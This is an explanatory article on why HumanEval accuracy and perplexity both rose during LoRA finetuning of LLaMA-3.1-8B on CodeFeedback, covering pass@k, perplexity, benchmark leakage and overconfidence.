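# Memorisation and HumanEval scores: what it means when perplexity and accuracy both rise during finetuning

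## HumanEval, accuracy and perplexity

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes code. They usually report accuracy, the percentage of problems for which the model's program passes the benchmark's tests. They can also measure perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the solutions that the benchmark's makers wrote. People who finetune a model (train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset) normally hope that accuracy will rise and perplexity will fall. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a finetuning run in which both rose. This result has more than one possible interpretation, and choosing between them requires attention to what the two numbers measure and which data the model was trained on.

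### The benchmark

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval to test Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT models that they had trained further on 159 GB of Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. Engineers and researchers at OpenAI wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten public repositories of answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces. A model trained on those files could do well on a Codeforces problem by reproducing an answer. New problems made this less likely, although Chen and colleagues noted that writing them by hand did not guarantee novelty. The problems are now on GitHub themselves, as OpenAI warns on the dataset's page, so later collections of GitHub code will probably include them.

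Every item has a prompt, a reference solution and some unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare its output with the right answer. There are 7.7 tests per problem on average. Item 23, which *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a rival benchmark, reprints as a representative example, is one of the simplest. The prompt is the opening of a function, with a short description of what the function should do:

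```python
def strlen(string: str) -> int:
    """ Return length of given string ... """
```

The full prompt has two worked examples where the dots are, showing that an empty string should give 0 and the string "abc" should give 3.

The reference solution completes the function in one line:

```python
    return len(string)
```

A completion counts as correct if it passes three tests, which check that the function returns 0 for an empty string, 1 for a single letter and 9 for a jumble of nine letters.

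HumanEval problems vary widely in difficulty. In a single attempt, the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, had a 90% chance of solving a problem about adding one to every number in a list, a 17% chance on one about summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance on one about undoing a simple letter-shuffling code.

Earlier work had mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, for example with BLEU, a score based on overlapping sequences of words. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same job, and they found that wrong programs from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than right ones. Their samples for a problem about prime numbers show why. One correct program divides by every smaller number, while another tries only odd divisors up to the square root. One of the wrong programs has almost the same loop as the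 reference solution but lacks the line that rejects the number 1. HumanEval therefore ignores resemblance, and its software, OpenAI's *human eval*, runs each completion against the tests and records it as passed, failed or timed out.

### Accuracy and pass@k

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore differ, and one may pass where the other fails. Pass@k allows for this variation by measuring the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests.

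The obvious way to measure it is to generate exactly k programs per problem, but the result then varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number n of programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k that contain no correct program. The symbol in front of the bracket means an average over all the problems.

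If a problem has n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 are correct, then for k = 1 the fraction of failures is 7/10 and the estimate is 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimated chance that at least one of the five is correct is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

A simpler method uses the success rate of 0.3 to calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, but Chen and colleagues showed that it gives answers that are too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing five times from the same ten programs and putting each one back, so a single failure can count more than once. Their estimator is unbiased. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, any group of k independent attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected fraction of groups that fail entirely is also (1 − p)^k.

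*CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on generating code in several programming languages, states that at k = 1 the formula reduces to the proportion of correct programs. This is what people usually mean by a HumanEval score, and it is also called "accuracy". With one program per problem, each problem is worth about 0.61 percentage points. The score also depends on the sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred attempts help little if they are all alike. HumanEval is old by the field's standards, but researchers still run it on smaller open models, as in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

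### Perplexity

To measure perplexity on HumanEval, nobody needs the model to write a program. The evaluator supplies the prompt and the reference solution, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of that solution, given the prompt and the solution's earlier tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

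Here x is the prompt, the y's are the tokens of the solution, and T is the number of those tokens. The quantity inside the outer brackets is the average loss per token, so loss and perplexity on a given text rise and fall together.

Suppose a model's tokenizer splits `return len(string)` into the four tokens `return`, `len`, `(string` and `)`, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.223, 0.693, 0.105 and 0.105. Their mean is 0.282, and the exponential of that mean is the perplexity, about 1.33. A perplexity of 1 would mean complete certainty at every step, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to an even choice between two tokens each time. Perplexity has no upper limit, and one token can change it greatly in a short solution. If the probability of `return` were 0.001 and the others stayed the same, the perplexity would be about 7.05.

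A model with that second set of probabilities might still solve the problem reliably. It might nearly always write a program that sets a counter to zero, then loops through the string and adds one for each character. That program passes all three tests, so the model's accuracy on the item is at its maximum, even though its perplexity on the reference solution is still 7. This can happen because accuracy depends on the program the model writes, while perplexity depends on the probability it gives to one program that somebody else wrote. A model can also give high probability to nearly every token of the reference solution and still fail the tests, because one wrong character can break a program.

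### Finetuning and overfitting

Pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, uses a very large and mixed body of text. In supervised finetuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of prompts with solutions. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each token of the solutions more probable. It therefore lowers the same loss that underlies perplexity, but measured on the training solutions.

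An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Ruan and colleagues mostly trained for ten epochs in batches of 128 examples, so with a dataset of 10,000 examples, they adjusted the model's weights about 78 times per epoch and used each example ten times. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and in their main comparison it ranged from 0.000002 to 0.0005.

Full finetuning changes all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), published by Hu and colleagues in 2022, uses less memory because it leaves the original weights as they are and trains small added matrices instead. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by r and one r by 4,096, where r is a small number called the rank. At the rank of 64 that Ruan and colleagues used, the two thin matrices together contain about 524,000 numbers, roughly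 3% of the 16.8 million in W.

Developers normally use three separate sets of data. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings and decide which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to keep. They use the test set for the final measurement. In their mathematics experiments, for example, Ruan and colleagues trained on 100,000 problems from the MetaMathQA collection, validated on unused problems from the same collection, and tested on GSM8K, a separate set of school-level word problems from which MetaMathQA is partly derived. HumanEval has only a test set. A developer who tries ten checkpoints on HumanEval and reports the best score has in effect used the test set for validation, so the reported score is likely to be somewhat too high.

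These sets make overfitting visible. In the textbook case, loss falls on both the training set and the test set early in training. Later, the training loss keeps falling but the test loss starts to rise, because the model is fitting peculiarities of the training examples. The test error, which is the share of wrong answers, also rises. In the terms used for HumanEval, test perplexity goes up and test accuracy goes down. A common remedy is to stop training when validation loss is lowest.

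That remedy relies on the assumption that loss and error measure the same thing. This is reasonable when each question has one acceptable answer and the loss is computed on that answer. It is a weaker assumption for HumanEval, where the loss is computed on a reference program that may differ from the generated program used to measure error.

### How the training data should affect perplexity

If the model trains on HumanEval itself, including the reference solutions, perplexity on those solutions should fall towards 1, since training lowers the loss on exactly those tokens. Ruan and colleagues saw this with their mathematics data, where perplexity on the training problems fell throughout. Accuracy should rise too, though the rise would be weak evidence of how the model does on new problems. The fall in perplexity is less certain if the leaked copy of a problem comes with a different solution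 from the official one, because the model could then learn to pass the tests without giving the official solution much more probability than before.

Finetuning on unrelated data, such as recipes or medical notes, should instead make perplexity drift upwards and accuracy stay level or fall, by an amount that depends on the learning rate and the length of training. Such data does not make the reference solutions more probable, and changing the weights is likely to disturb some of what the model learned about code in pretraining. The mathematics experiments offer some indirect support. At high learning rates, test perplexity rose more on GSM8K than on the unused MetaMathQA problems, which Ruan and colleagues attribute to GSM8K being further from the training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because both sets are fairly close to that data.

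It is hardest to predict whether perplexity will rise or fall when the finetuning data resembles HumanEval in format and content without copying it. Chen and colleagues built such a dataset from about 10,000 contest and interview problems and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, which they filtered and laid out like HumanEval prompts. Finetuning on it raised the accuracy of the largest Codex model from 28.8% to 37.7%. The model learns to follow a short description with a compact, working function, which should make the reference solutions more probable. With repeated passes, it may also learn the particular style of its training solutions, which would make other ways of writing the same function less probable. Perplexity should therefore fall at first and may rise later, as it did on the mathematics tests at high learning rates. Chen and colleagues stopped training when validation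 loss levelled off, which would have limited any later rise.

Near-benchmark data is sometimes hard to distinguish from the benchmark itself. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) compares HumanEval prompts with their closest matches in a finetuning dataset made with Evol-Instruct, a technique in which a language model rewrites existing instructions into new ones. One match asks for the longest string in a list, with the same function name as the HumanEval problem and almost the same examples. Because it only rewords the problem, training on it could lower perplexity much as training on the original would. Another match adds an input to HumanEval's problem about piles of stones, so its solution may or may not look like the official one.

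For their HumanEval experiment, Ruan and colleagues finetuned a model on 10,000 examples from a separate coding dataset. That kind of training can raise perplexity, whereas training on the reference solutions should have lowered it.

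## The experiment in which HumanEval accuracy and perplexity both rose

Ruan and colleagues used LoRA to finetune LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from CodeFeedback, a public collection of programming questions and answers. They trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. The model's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 37.80% to 50.61%, while its perplexity on the reference solutions rose from 1.66 to 4.08.

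They call this state over-memorisation, and define it as a stage of finetuning at which a model has memorised its training data to excess and has high perplexity on test data, but still has good test accuracy. If training goes on long enough, accuracy may also drop sharply, which they call overfitting. The definition has no numerical threshold for "high" perplexity, so in practice it means high compared with an earlier point in the same run. Most of their experiments concern mathematics, and the code experiment was one of several checks on whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

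### What CodeFeedback contains

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built CodeFeedback in *OpenCodeInterpreter* to train models to revise their code after an error message or a user's comment. They began with 287,000 queries from four public datasets. Two were made with Evol-Instruct, a rewriting technique. The third contained problems that a language model generated from snippets of open-source code, and the fourth was the Python part of the ShareGPT collection.

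They then had a language model, Qwen-72B-Chat, rate the complexity of each query and its answer from 1 to 5, and kept only those rated 4 or 5. They ran this filter with two prompts, which left 156,000 single questions with answers. The filter did not measure resemblance to HumanEval.

They made most of a second collection, of 68,000 dialogues, from this pool. For about 51,000 of them, GPT-3.5 wrote a first answer, the researchers ran its code, and GPT-4 responded to the outcome, for up to three rounds. GPT-4 also played a user complaining about bugs, speed or style. The researchers made another 16,600 dialogues by joining similar questions together. The remaining thousand or so are deliberate mistakes with their corrections, and problems from the practice site LeetCode.

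Ruan and colleagues say only that they used 10,000 examples from CodeFeedback, which could mean its collection of single questions or its collection of dialogues. Answers in both tend to mix explanation with code, whereas a HumanEval reference solution is the body of a function. CodeFeedback is therefore closer to HumanEval in content than in format.

### The results

The perplexities and accuracies below are the published ones, and the other columns follow from them by arithmetic.

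| Epoch | Perplexity | Average loss per token | Typical probability of a reference token | Accuracy | Problems solved (of 164) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 37.80% | 62 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 46.95% | 77 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 48.17% | 79 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 50.61% | 83 |
| 8 | 3.26 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 48.17% | 79 |
| 10 | 4.08 | 1.41 | 0.25 | 50.61% | 83 |

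Perplexity rose from 1.66 to 4.08, so the typical probability that the model gives to a token of the reference solution fell from about 0.60 to 0.25. This typical probability is the geometric mean over the solution's tokens, and it equals 1 divided by the perplexity. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the same rise in perplexity would make a 50-token solution about 3 × 10¹⁹ times less probable.

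These figures are averages, so the values for individual solutions could vary widely. Ruan and colleagues define perplexity for a single solution. If they averaged 164 such values, a few short solutions that each contain one very improbable token could account for much of the rise. The difference in format could produce such tokens, since a model that has learned to begin with an explanation will assign low probability to a solution that begins with code.

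The accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of problems, as they should if the model wrote one program for each. The model solved 21 more problems at the end than at the start. It had gained 15 of the 21 by epoch 2, when the loss had risen by only about a tenth of its total increase. Over the next eight epochs, perplexity more than doubled, and the number of solved problems ranged from 77 to 83.

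A difference of six problems is too small to mean much on a test of this length. If we treat the 164 problems as a random sample of similar problems, the standard error of a score near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{164}} \approx 0.039$$

or 3.9 percentage points, which is between six and seven problems. The gain after epoch 2 was 3.7 points. Accuracy also dropped by four problems between epochs 6 and 8 and then recovered, which suggests that movements of this size are ordinary.

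Because the model faced the same problems each time, a stricter comparison would count how many it newly solved and how many it newly failed, which the totals do not show. If the model gained six problems after epoch 2 and lost none, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but if it gained 16 and lost ten, the same net gain could easily be chance. The early gain of 15 is more secure, because even a gain of 25 problems and a loss of ten would be hard to attribute to chance.

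Training also adds variation, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices are partly random. To report this variation, Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on 20,000 CodeFeedback examples with three different random seeds. They also reviewed 64 papers on efficient finetuning methods and found that only nine clearly documented repeated training of both the new method and its main rival, with a measure of the resulting uncertainty. Ruan and colleagues give one HumanEval figure per epoch, with no measure of spread.

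The experiment therefore shows that accuracy can hold steady while perplexity rises a lot. It gives little reason to think that the rise in perplexity caused the gain in accuracy. If it had, most of the gain should have come after epoch 2, when most of the rise in perplexity occurred. The accuracy results after epoch 2 are consistent with a small real improvement, a small real decline or no change.

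Ruan and colleagues also finetuned the model on the same data at other learning rates. They published those results as curves without the underlying numbers, and presented them as further examples of over-memorisation on HumanEval. The arithmetic above applies only to the run with a learning rate of 0.0002.

### The same pattern on other tasks

The result on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, is more reliable than the HumanEval result. At a learning rate of 0.0002, accuracy was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, while perplexity rose to about 4.5 times its epoch-3 value. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error is about 1.2 points, and a large drop in accuracy would have been noticeable.

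GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a weaker case. Ruan and colleagues trained on 300 of the questions and tested on the rest. Perplexity fell from 4.80 to 4.51 by epoch 2, then rose to 40.53 by epoch 10. Accuracy rose from 5.41% to 21.62% and then to 25.00%. GPQA questions normally come with four possible answers, so if the researchers kept that format, random guessing would also score about 25%. In that case, the early improvement may have come largely from learning to state an answer in the expected form. Accuracy did not fall as perplexity rose, but the model may never have had much real ability to answer the questions.

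For open-ended writing, they used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model (here GPT-4o) compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for length. They trained on 10,000 examples of general instructions.

| Epoch | Perplexity | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 0.21% |
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.93% |
| 2 | 2.95 | 7.60% |
| 3 | 3.23 | 10.27% |
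| 6 | 6.67 | 11.61% |
| 8 | 12.65 | 10.08% |
| 10 | 21.88 | 10.77% |

Perplexity was lowest after one epoch, but stopping training then would have missed almost half of the eventual win rate. Most of the later improvement came by epoch 3, when perplexity was still close to its minimum. Perplexity rose much more after that, with no clear benefit.

On HumanEval, perplexity was already higher at epoch 2 than at the start. It may have dipped in between, as it did on AlpacaEval and GSM8K, but the epoch 1 figure isn't published. It had less room to fall on HumanEval because it started at only 1.66.

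*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related pattern in models finetuned on long chains of reasoning. With more epochs, loss on held-out finetuning data rose substantially, but accuracy on all three benchmarks improved, levelling off once the models had memorised nearly all of their training data. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer, which a model can do without giving more probability to any particular solution.

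### What brings on over-memorisation

Ruan and colleagues studied the conditions for over-memorisation in more detail on mathematics. A high learning rate made it happen sooner. At learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.0005, test perplexity fell and then rose within ten epochs. At 0.000002, the model had not memorised its training problems after ten epochs, and its accuracy on them was below 70%.

A low learning rate delays the effect but does not prevent it. At a learning rate of 0.00002, test perplexity was still fairly low after ten epochs. When the researchers extended training to 20 epochs, perplexity reached 16, similar to the level at 0.0002, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed above 70%.

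The code experiment gives some evidence that repetition matters as well as the size of each update. The run had about 780 updates over ten epochs, or about 78 per epoch. The standard settings in Ruan and colleagues' experiments raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 updates, so it would have peaked early in the second epoch. Schedules like this usually then lower the rate steadily to zero. If this one did, the updates got smaller for most of the run, yet the loss on HumanEval's solutions rose by 0.09 over the first two epochs, by more than 0.2 over epochs 7 and 8, and by more than 0.2 again over epochs 9 and 10.

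Full finetuning led to higher test perplexity than the LoRA-based methods, and the rise began earlier, at around epoch 3. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to full finetuning changing more weights. To check, they made a LoRA variant that differed only in training two additional kinds of weight matrix. Its perplexity was higher than ordinary LoRA's, as expected under their explanation.

Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the larger ones reached lower test perplexity early in training, but their perplexity later rose faster and went higher. This range of sizes is too narrow to show how much the effect grows in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two models from other developers, also showed rising perplexity with stable or improving accuracy on mathematics.

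HumanEval accuracy and perplexity both rose with 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 training examples, although the best learning rate fell from 0.0002 for the smallest set to 0.00002 for the largest. One likely reason is that an epoch on a larger dataset contains more updates. Ten epochs take about 390 updates on 5,000 examples and about 7,800 on 100,000, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to how far training has gone.

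### Limits of the code experiment

Ruan and colleagues did not train the model on HumanEval itself, and the rise in perplexity is consistent with that. But the rise does not rule out leakage, because CodeFeedback could contain reworded HumanEval problems with different solutions. Ruan and colleagues report no check for overlap between CodeFeedback and HumanEval.

When Zheng and colleagues released CodeFeedback, they checked it for runs of consecutive lines that also appeared in HumanEval. The duplicate rates were 1.19% for runs of five lines, 0.53% for six and zero for seven. Most of the duplicates were generic code, and the team concluded that the risk of leakage was low. But this method finds only exact copies, so it would miss a reworded problem with renamed variables, and it is of little use for a reference solution only a line or two long.

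Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?*, used a more sensitive measure and reached the opposite conclusion. For each HumanEval problem, they found the training example that contained the largest proportion of the problem's short word sequences, then averaged these proportions. The average was about 5% for most coding datasets and 30.5% for CodeFeedback. They removed the 3.4% of CodeFeedback examples responsible for most of the overlap and finetuned LLaMA3-8B again. Its HumanEval score fell from 64.0% to 56.7%, a difference of 12 problems.

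They removed 2,249 of the 66,383 examples in their version of CodeFeedback, which was close in size to the collection of dialogues. If Ruan and colleagues drew their 10,000 examples at random from the same version, they would have included about 340 of the suspect ones. Leaked problems could then explain part of the 15-problem gain by epoch 2, but the published results don't show how much.

There is also no direct evidence that the model memorised CodeFeedback. On mathematics, Ruan and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy on the training problems and saw memorisation develop. For code they report only the HumanEval results, so the label "over-memorised" rests on the rise in test perplexity and the analogy with mathematics. Their evidence that over-memorisation does harm comes from mathematics too, where the over-memorised model did slightly worse than an earlier checkpoint when they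 changed the prompts or used less familiar problems. They did not run the code model on altered versions of HumanEval.

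## How perplexity can rise without accuracy falling

Perplexity is measured only on the reference solution, but a problem has many correct programs. Finetuning can therefore make the reference solution less likely without making the model's own programs worse. Perplexity can also rise because the model has become more certain of choices it was already making, including some that differ from the reference solution. Both can happen in the same training run.

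### Probability can move to another correct program

Suppose that, before finetuning, the model solves the string-length problem with the reference solution, `return len(string)`, with probability 0.30, writes a loop that counts the characters with probability 0.20, and otherwise writes a wrong program. The finetuning data contains many explicit loops, and the probabilities change as follows.

| | Before | After |
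|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Another correct program | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| All wrong programs | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Chance that a sampled program passes | 50% | 80% |
| Loss on the reference solution | 1.20 nats | 3.91 nats |

The loss is summed over the whole solution and measured in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. If the solution has four tokens, its perplexity rises from 1.35 to 2.66. The model now solves the problem more often, but it almost never writes the solution used to calculate perplexity.

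The loss on the reference solution would rise by the same amount if the lost probability went to wrong programs instead. The reference would then have a probability of 0.02, the loop 0.20 and the wrong programs 0.78, so only 22% of samples would pass.

It does set a minimum for accuracy. The reference solution is one of the programs that pass, so the chance of passing is at least as high as the reference's own probability:

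$$P(\text{pass}) \geq e^{-L}$$

where L is the total loss on the solution. In the example, the minimum drops from 30% to 2%. For longer solutions it is close to zero from the start. At LLaMA-3.1-8B's initial perplexity of 1.66, a 50-token solution has a probability of about 1 in 100 billion, yet the model solved 62 of the 164 problems before any finetuning. Some solutions will have been far more probable than this average suggests, but most of the longer programs that passed probably differed from the reference already, if only in a variable name.

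Ruan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their mathematics results. A problem has one right answer but often several valid methods for reaching it, and the reference solution shows only one. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the final answers they scored don't show which method the model used.

### What the training gradient does

In an appendix, Ruan and colleagues trace the rise in perplexity to the loss function used in finetuning. At each position in a text, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. If the next token in the training solution is y_t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of token j is

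$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t(j)} = p_t(j) - \mathbf{1}\{j = y_t\}$$

The last term is 1 for the token in the training solution and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the training token's logit goes up and all the others go down.

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.50 to `return`, 0.30 to `count` and 0.20 to `if` as the first token of a function, and the training solution starts with `count`. The gradients of the loss with respect to the three logits are 0.50, −0.70 and 0.20. Subtracting them from the logits in a single large step changes the probabilities to about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. A function that starts with `return` may also be correct, but the loss doesn't depend on which programs would pass a test, so training makes every alternative to `count` less probable.

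The formula pushes more probable alternatives down harder, although Ruan and colleagues describe this suppression as uniform. In the example, `return` loses 43% of its probability and `if` loses 24%. The most probable alternative to the training token falls fastest, and in code it will often be another good way to write the function. Ruan and colleagues also describe the decline as exponential, which is true of probability as a function of the logit. In ordinary gradient descent, however, the decline slows down because the pushes shrink as the training token's probability approaches 1.

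This explains why repeated training on one set of solutions discourages other solutions to the same problems. It does not directly explain what happens on HumanEval, because the formula applies to the prompts in the training data. A formula by Ren and Sutherland (2024), which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to study why models refuse harmless requests, covers the missing step. It approximates how one update on a training prompt x with answer y changes the model's predictions for a different prompt x′:

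$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here η is the learning rate and G is the gradient above. K measures how much a weight change that alters the logits for x also alters the logits for x′, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. If K is close to zero, the update has almost no effect on x′. If K is large and positive, the update tends to make the training token more probable after x′ too. This lowers the loss on the HumanEval solution if the solution has the same token at that point, and raises the loss if it has a different one. Finetuning on CodeFeedback could do both at different positions, and the gradient alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

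The gradient also doesn't explain why accuracy doesn't fall. Ruan and colleagues argue that accuracy survives because the model's dominant path is still valid. But training would reinforce a wrong path in the same way, so their explanation works only if the model's most probable programs were mostly right to begin with or became right early in training. They add that the same tokens have high perplexity in normally finetuned and over-memorised models, and that only the level of perplexity differs. If so, the model has mainly become more extreme in its existing choices, but the appendix contains no measurements to support their claim about the tokens.

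### Ranking and probability

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the resulting program depends only on which token ranks first at each step. A top-ranked token has the same effect whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

Perplexity depends on the probability of every reference token, and a few very improbable tokens can dominate the average. For example, in a 50-token reference solution, the model might rank the reference token first at 40 positions and a different token first at the other ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example has only two candidates at each position. Finetuning then makes the model more certain at every position without changing any ranking.

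| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 40 expected tokens | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Probability of each of the 10 unexpected tokens | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Average loss per token | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| Perplexity | 1.65 | 3.98 |

Perplexity has more than doubled even though four-fifths of the solution has become more probable. The ten unexpected tokens now account for over 99.9% of the total loss. Raising a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.9999 lowers its loss by only 0.05 nats, while reducing it from 0.10 to 0.001 raises the loss by 4.6 nats. Both perplexities are close to those in the HumanEval experiment, so a rise of that size can occur without changing the programs that greedy decoding produces.

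When computing perplexity, evaluators also feed the model the reference solution's tokens, even after the point where it would have written something else. From then on, perplexity measures how well the model predicts the rest of a program it would not have written.

If the software samples tokens at random instead, greater certainty can raise accuracy by itself. Suppose a program needs 50 right choices in a row. If each choice has a 0.98 probability of being right, the program succeeds 36% of the time. At 0.999, it succeeds 95% of the time. But where the top-ranked token is wrong, greater certainty removes the occasional lucky success. The overall score therefore rises only if the top-ranked tokens lead to a correct program on enough of the problems.

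### Overconfidence in image classifiers and language models

Researchers had earlier seen loss rise while accuracy improved in image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 categories. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value at epoch 250, the test loss and test error both dropped immediately. The test loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29% to 27%.

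Their explanation is that once the network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence. It also becomes more confident on test images, including the ones it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The image network had become overconfident, even though it was making fewer mistakes.

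Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, looked at where the extra loss came from. They trained a different network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and tracked the loss separately for test images it classified correctly and incorrectly. The late rise in test loss came entirely from the misclassified images, while loss on the correctly classified ones kept falling. They point out that a training image is classified correctly once the right category ranks first, but its loss reaches its minimum only when that category has a probability of 1. Larger weights produce larger logits, so the network can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its weights.

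On HumanEval, a reference token that the model does not rank first corresponds to a misclassified image. However, an image in these datasets has only one right label, while a token that differs from the reference may belong to a correct program. Even when there is only one right answer, overconfidence can raise perplexity without lowering accuracy.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work this out for a model that chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence c. If its accuracy is a, then

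$$\log(\text{perplexity}) = -a \log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$$

With 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80, perplexity is 1.65. If accuracy rises to 88% and confidence to 0.99, perplexity rises to 1.75. At 0.99 confidence, accuracy would have to reach about 89.3% to keep perplexity at 1.65.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps. On new strings of similar length, checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to predict better, with a correlation of −0.94 between perplexity and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so higher perplexity tended to go with better predictions, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. This suggests that perplexity is least reliable when the test differs from the training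 data, as HumanEval's bare functions differ from CodeFeedback's mixture of explanation and code. However, the task is very artificial, and they chose it because models generalise poorly to longer strings.

Language models usually avoid this problem in pretraining. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that all the pretrained models in its tests were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning. The paper attributes this to developers stopping pretraining before test loss starts to rise, whereas people who train image classifiers care about error and often keep training past that point. Finetuning for ten epochs, well past the point of lowest test loss, is closer to the image classifier case.

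There is some direct evidence that finetuning can make models overconfident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares models after one and ten epochs of finetuning on tasks including SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. With more training, the average log-probability of the models' own outputs rose, and their confidence became too high for the quality of an answer more often than it became too low. Ruan and colleagues also found greater overconfidence in their over-memorised mathematics model. A model's own output can become more probable while the reference solution becomes less probable, because the two compete for the same total probability.

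Overconfidence can be hard to separate from other causes. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained models for 96 epochs on text of low, medium and high quality. Better text gave better benchmark results, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. They attributed this to overconfidence. But their validation text came from a different web collection, so the medium-quality text may simply have resembled it more.

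### Temperature scaling as a test

Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction worked well for overconfident classifiers. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$q = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Developers choose the value that gives the lowest loss on held-out data, without changing the model's weights. Dividing every logit by the same positive temperature keeps the logits in the same order, so a classifier's top-ranked answer and accuracy stay the same.

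Temperature scaling can help explain why perplexity rose. In the 50-token example, dividing the finetuned model's logits by about 3.14 brings perplexity back from 3.98 to 1.65. If scaling also returned a real model's perplexity to its earlier level, overconfidence would be enough to explain the rise. If most of the rise remained at the best temperature, the model would probably have changed how it ranks tokens, for instance by moving from one correct way of writing a function to another.

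In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) applied temperature scaling to image classifiers trained with many wrong labels. The loss and error curves then moved together again, and the best temperature increased with the number of epochs, as expected if the networks were growing steadily more overconfident. Their experiment with LLaMA-2-7B, finetuned on chat data, is harder to interpret because it combined temperature scaling with averaging the weights of several checkpoints. Test perplexity fell from 3.76 to 3.46, but the share of wrongly predicted tokens also fell, from 32.8% to 29.7%. Temperature scaling cannot change that share, so the averaging must have caused at least part of the improvement.

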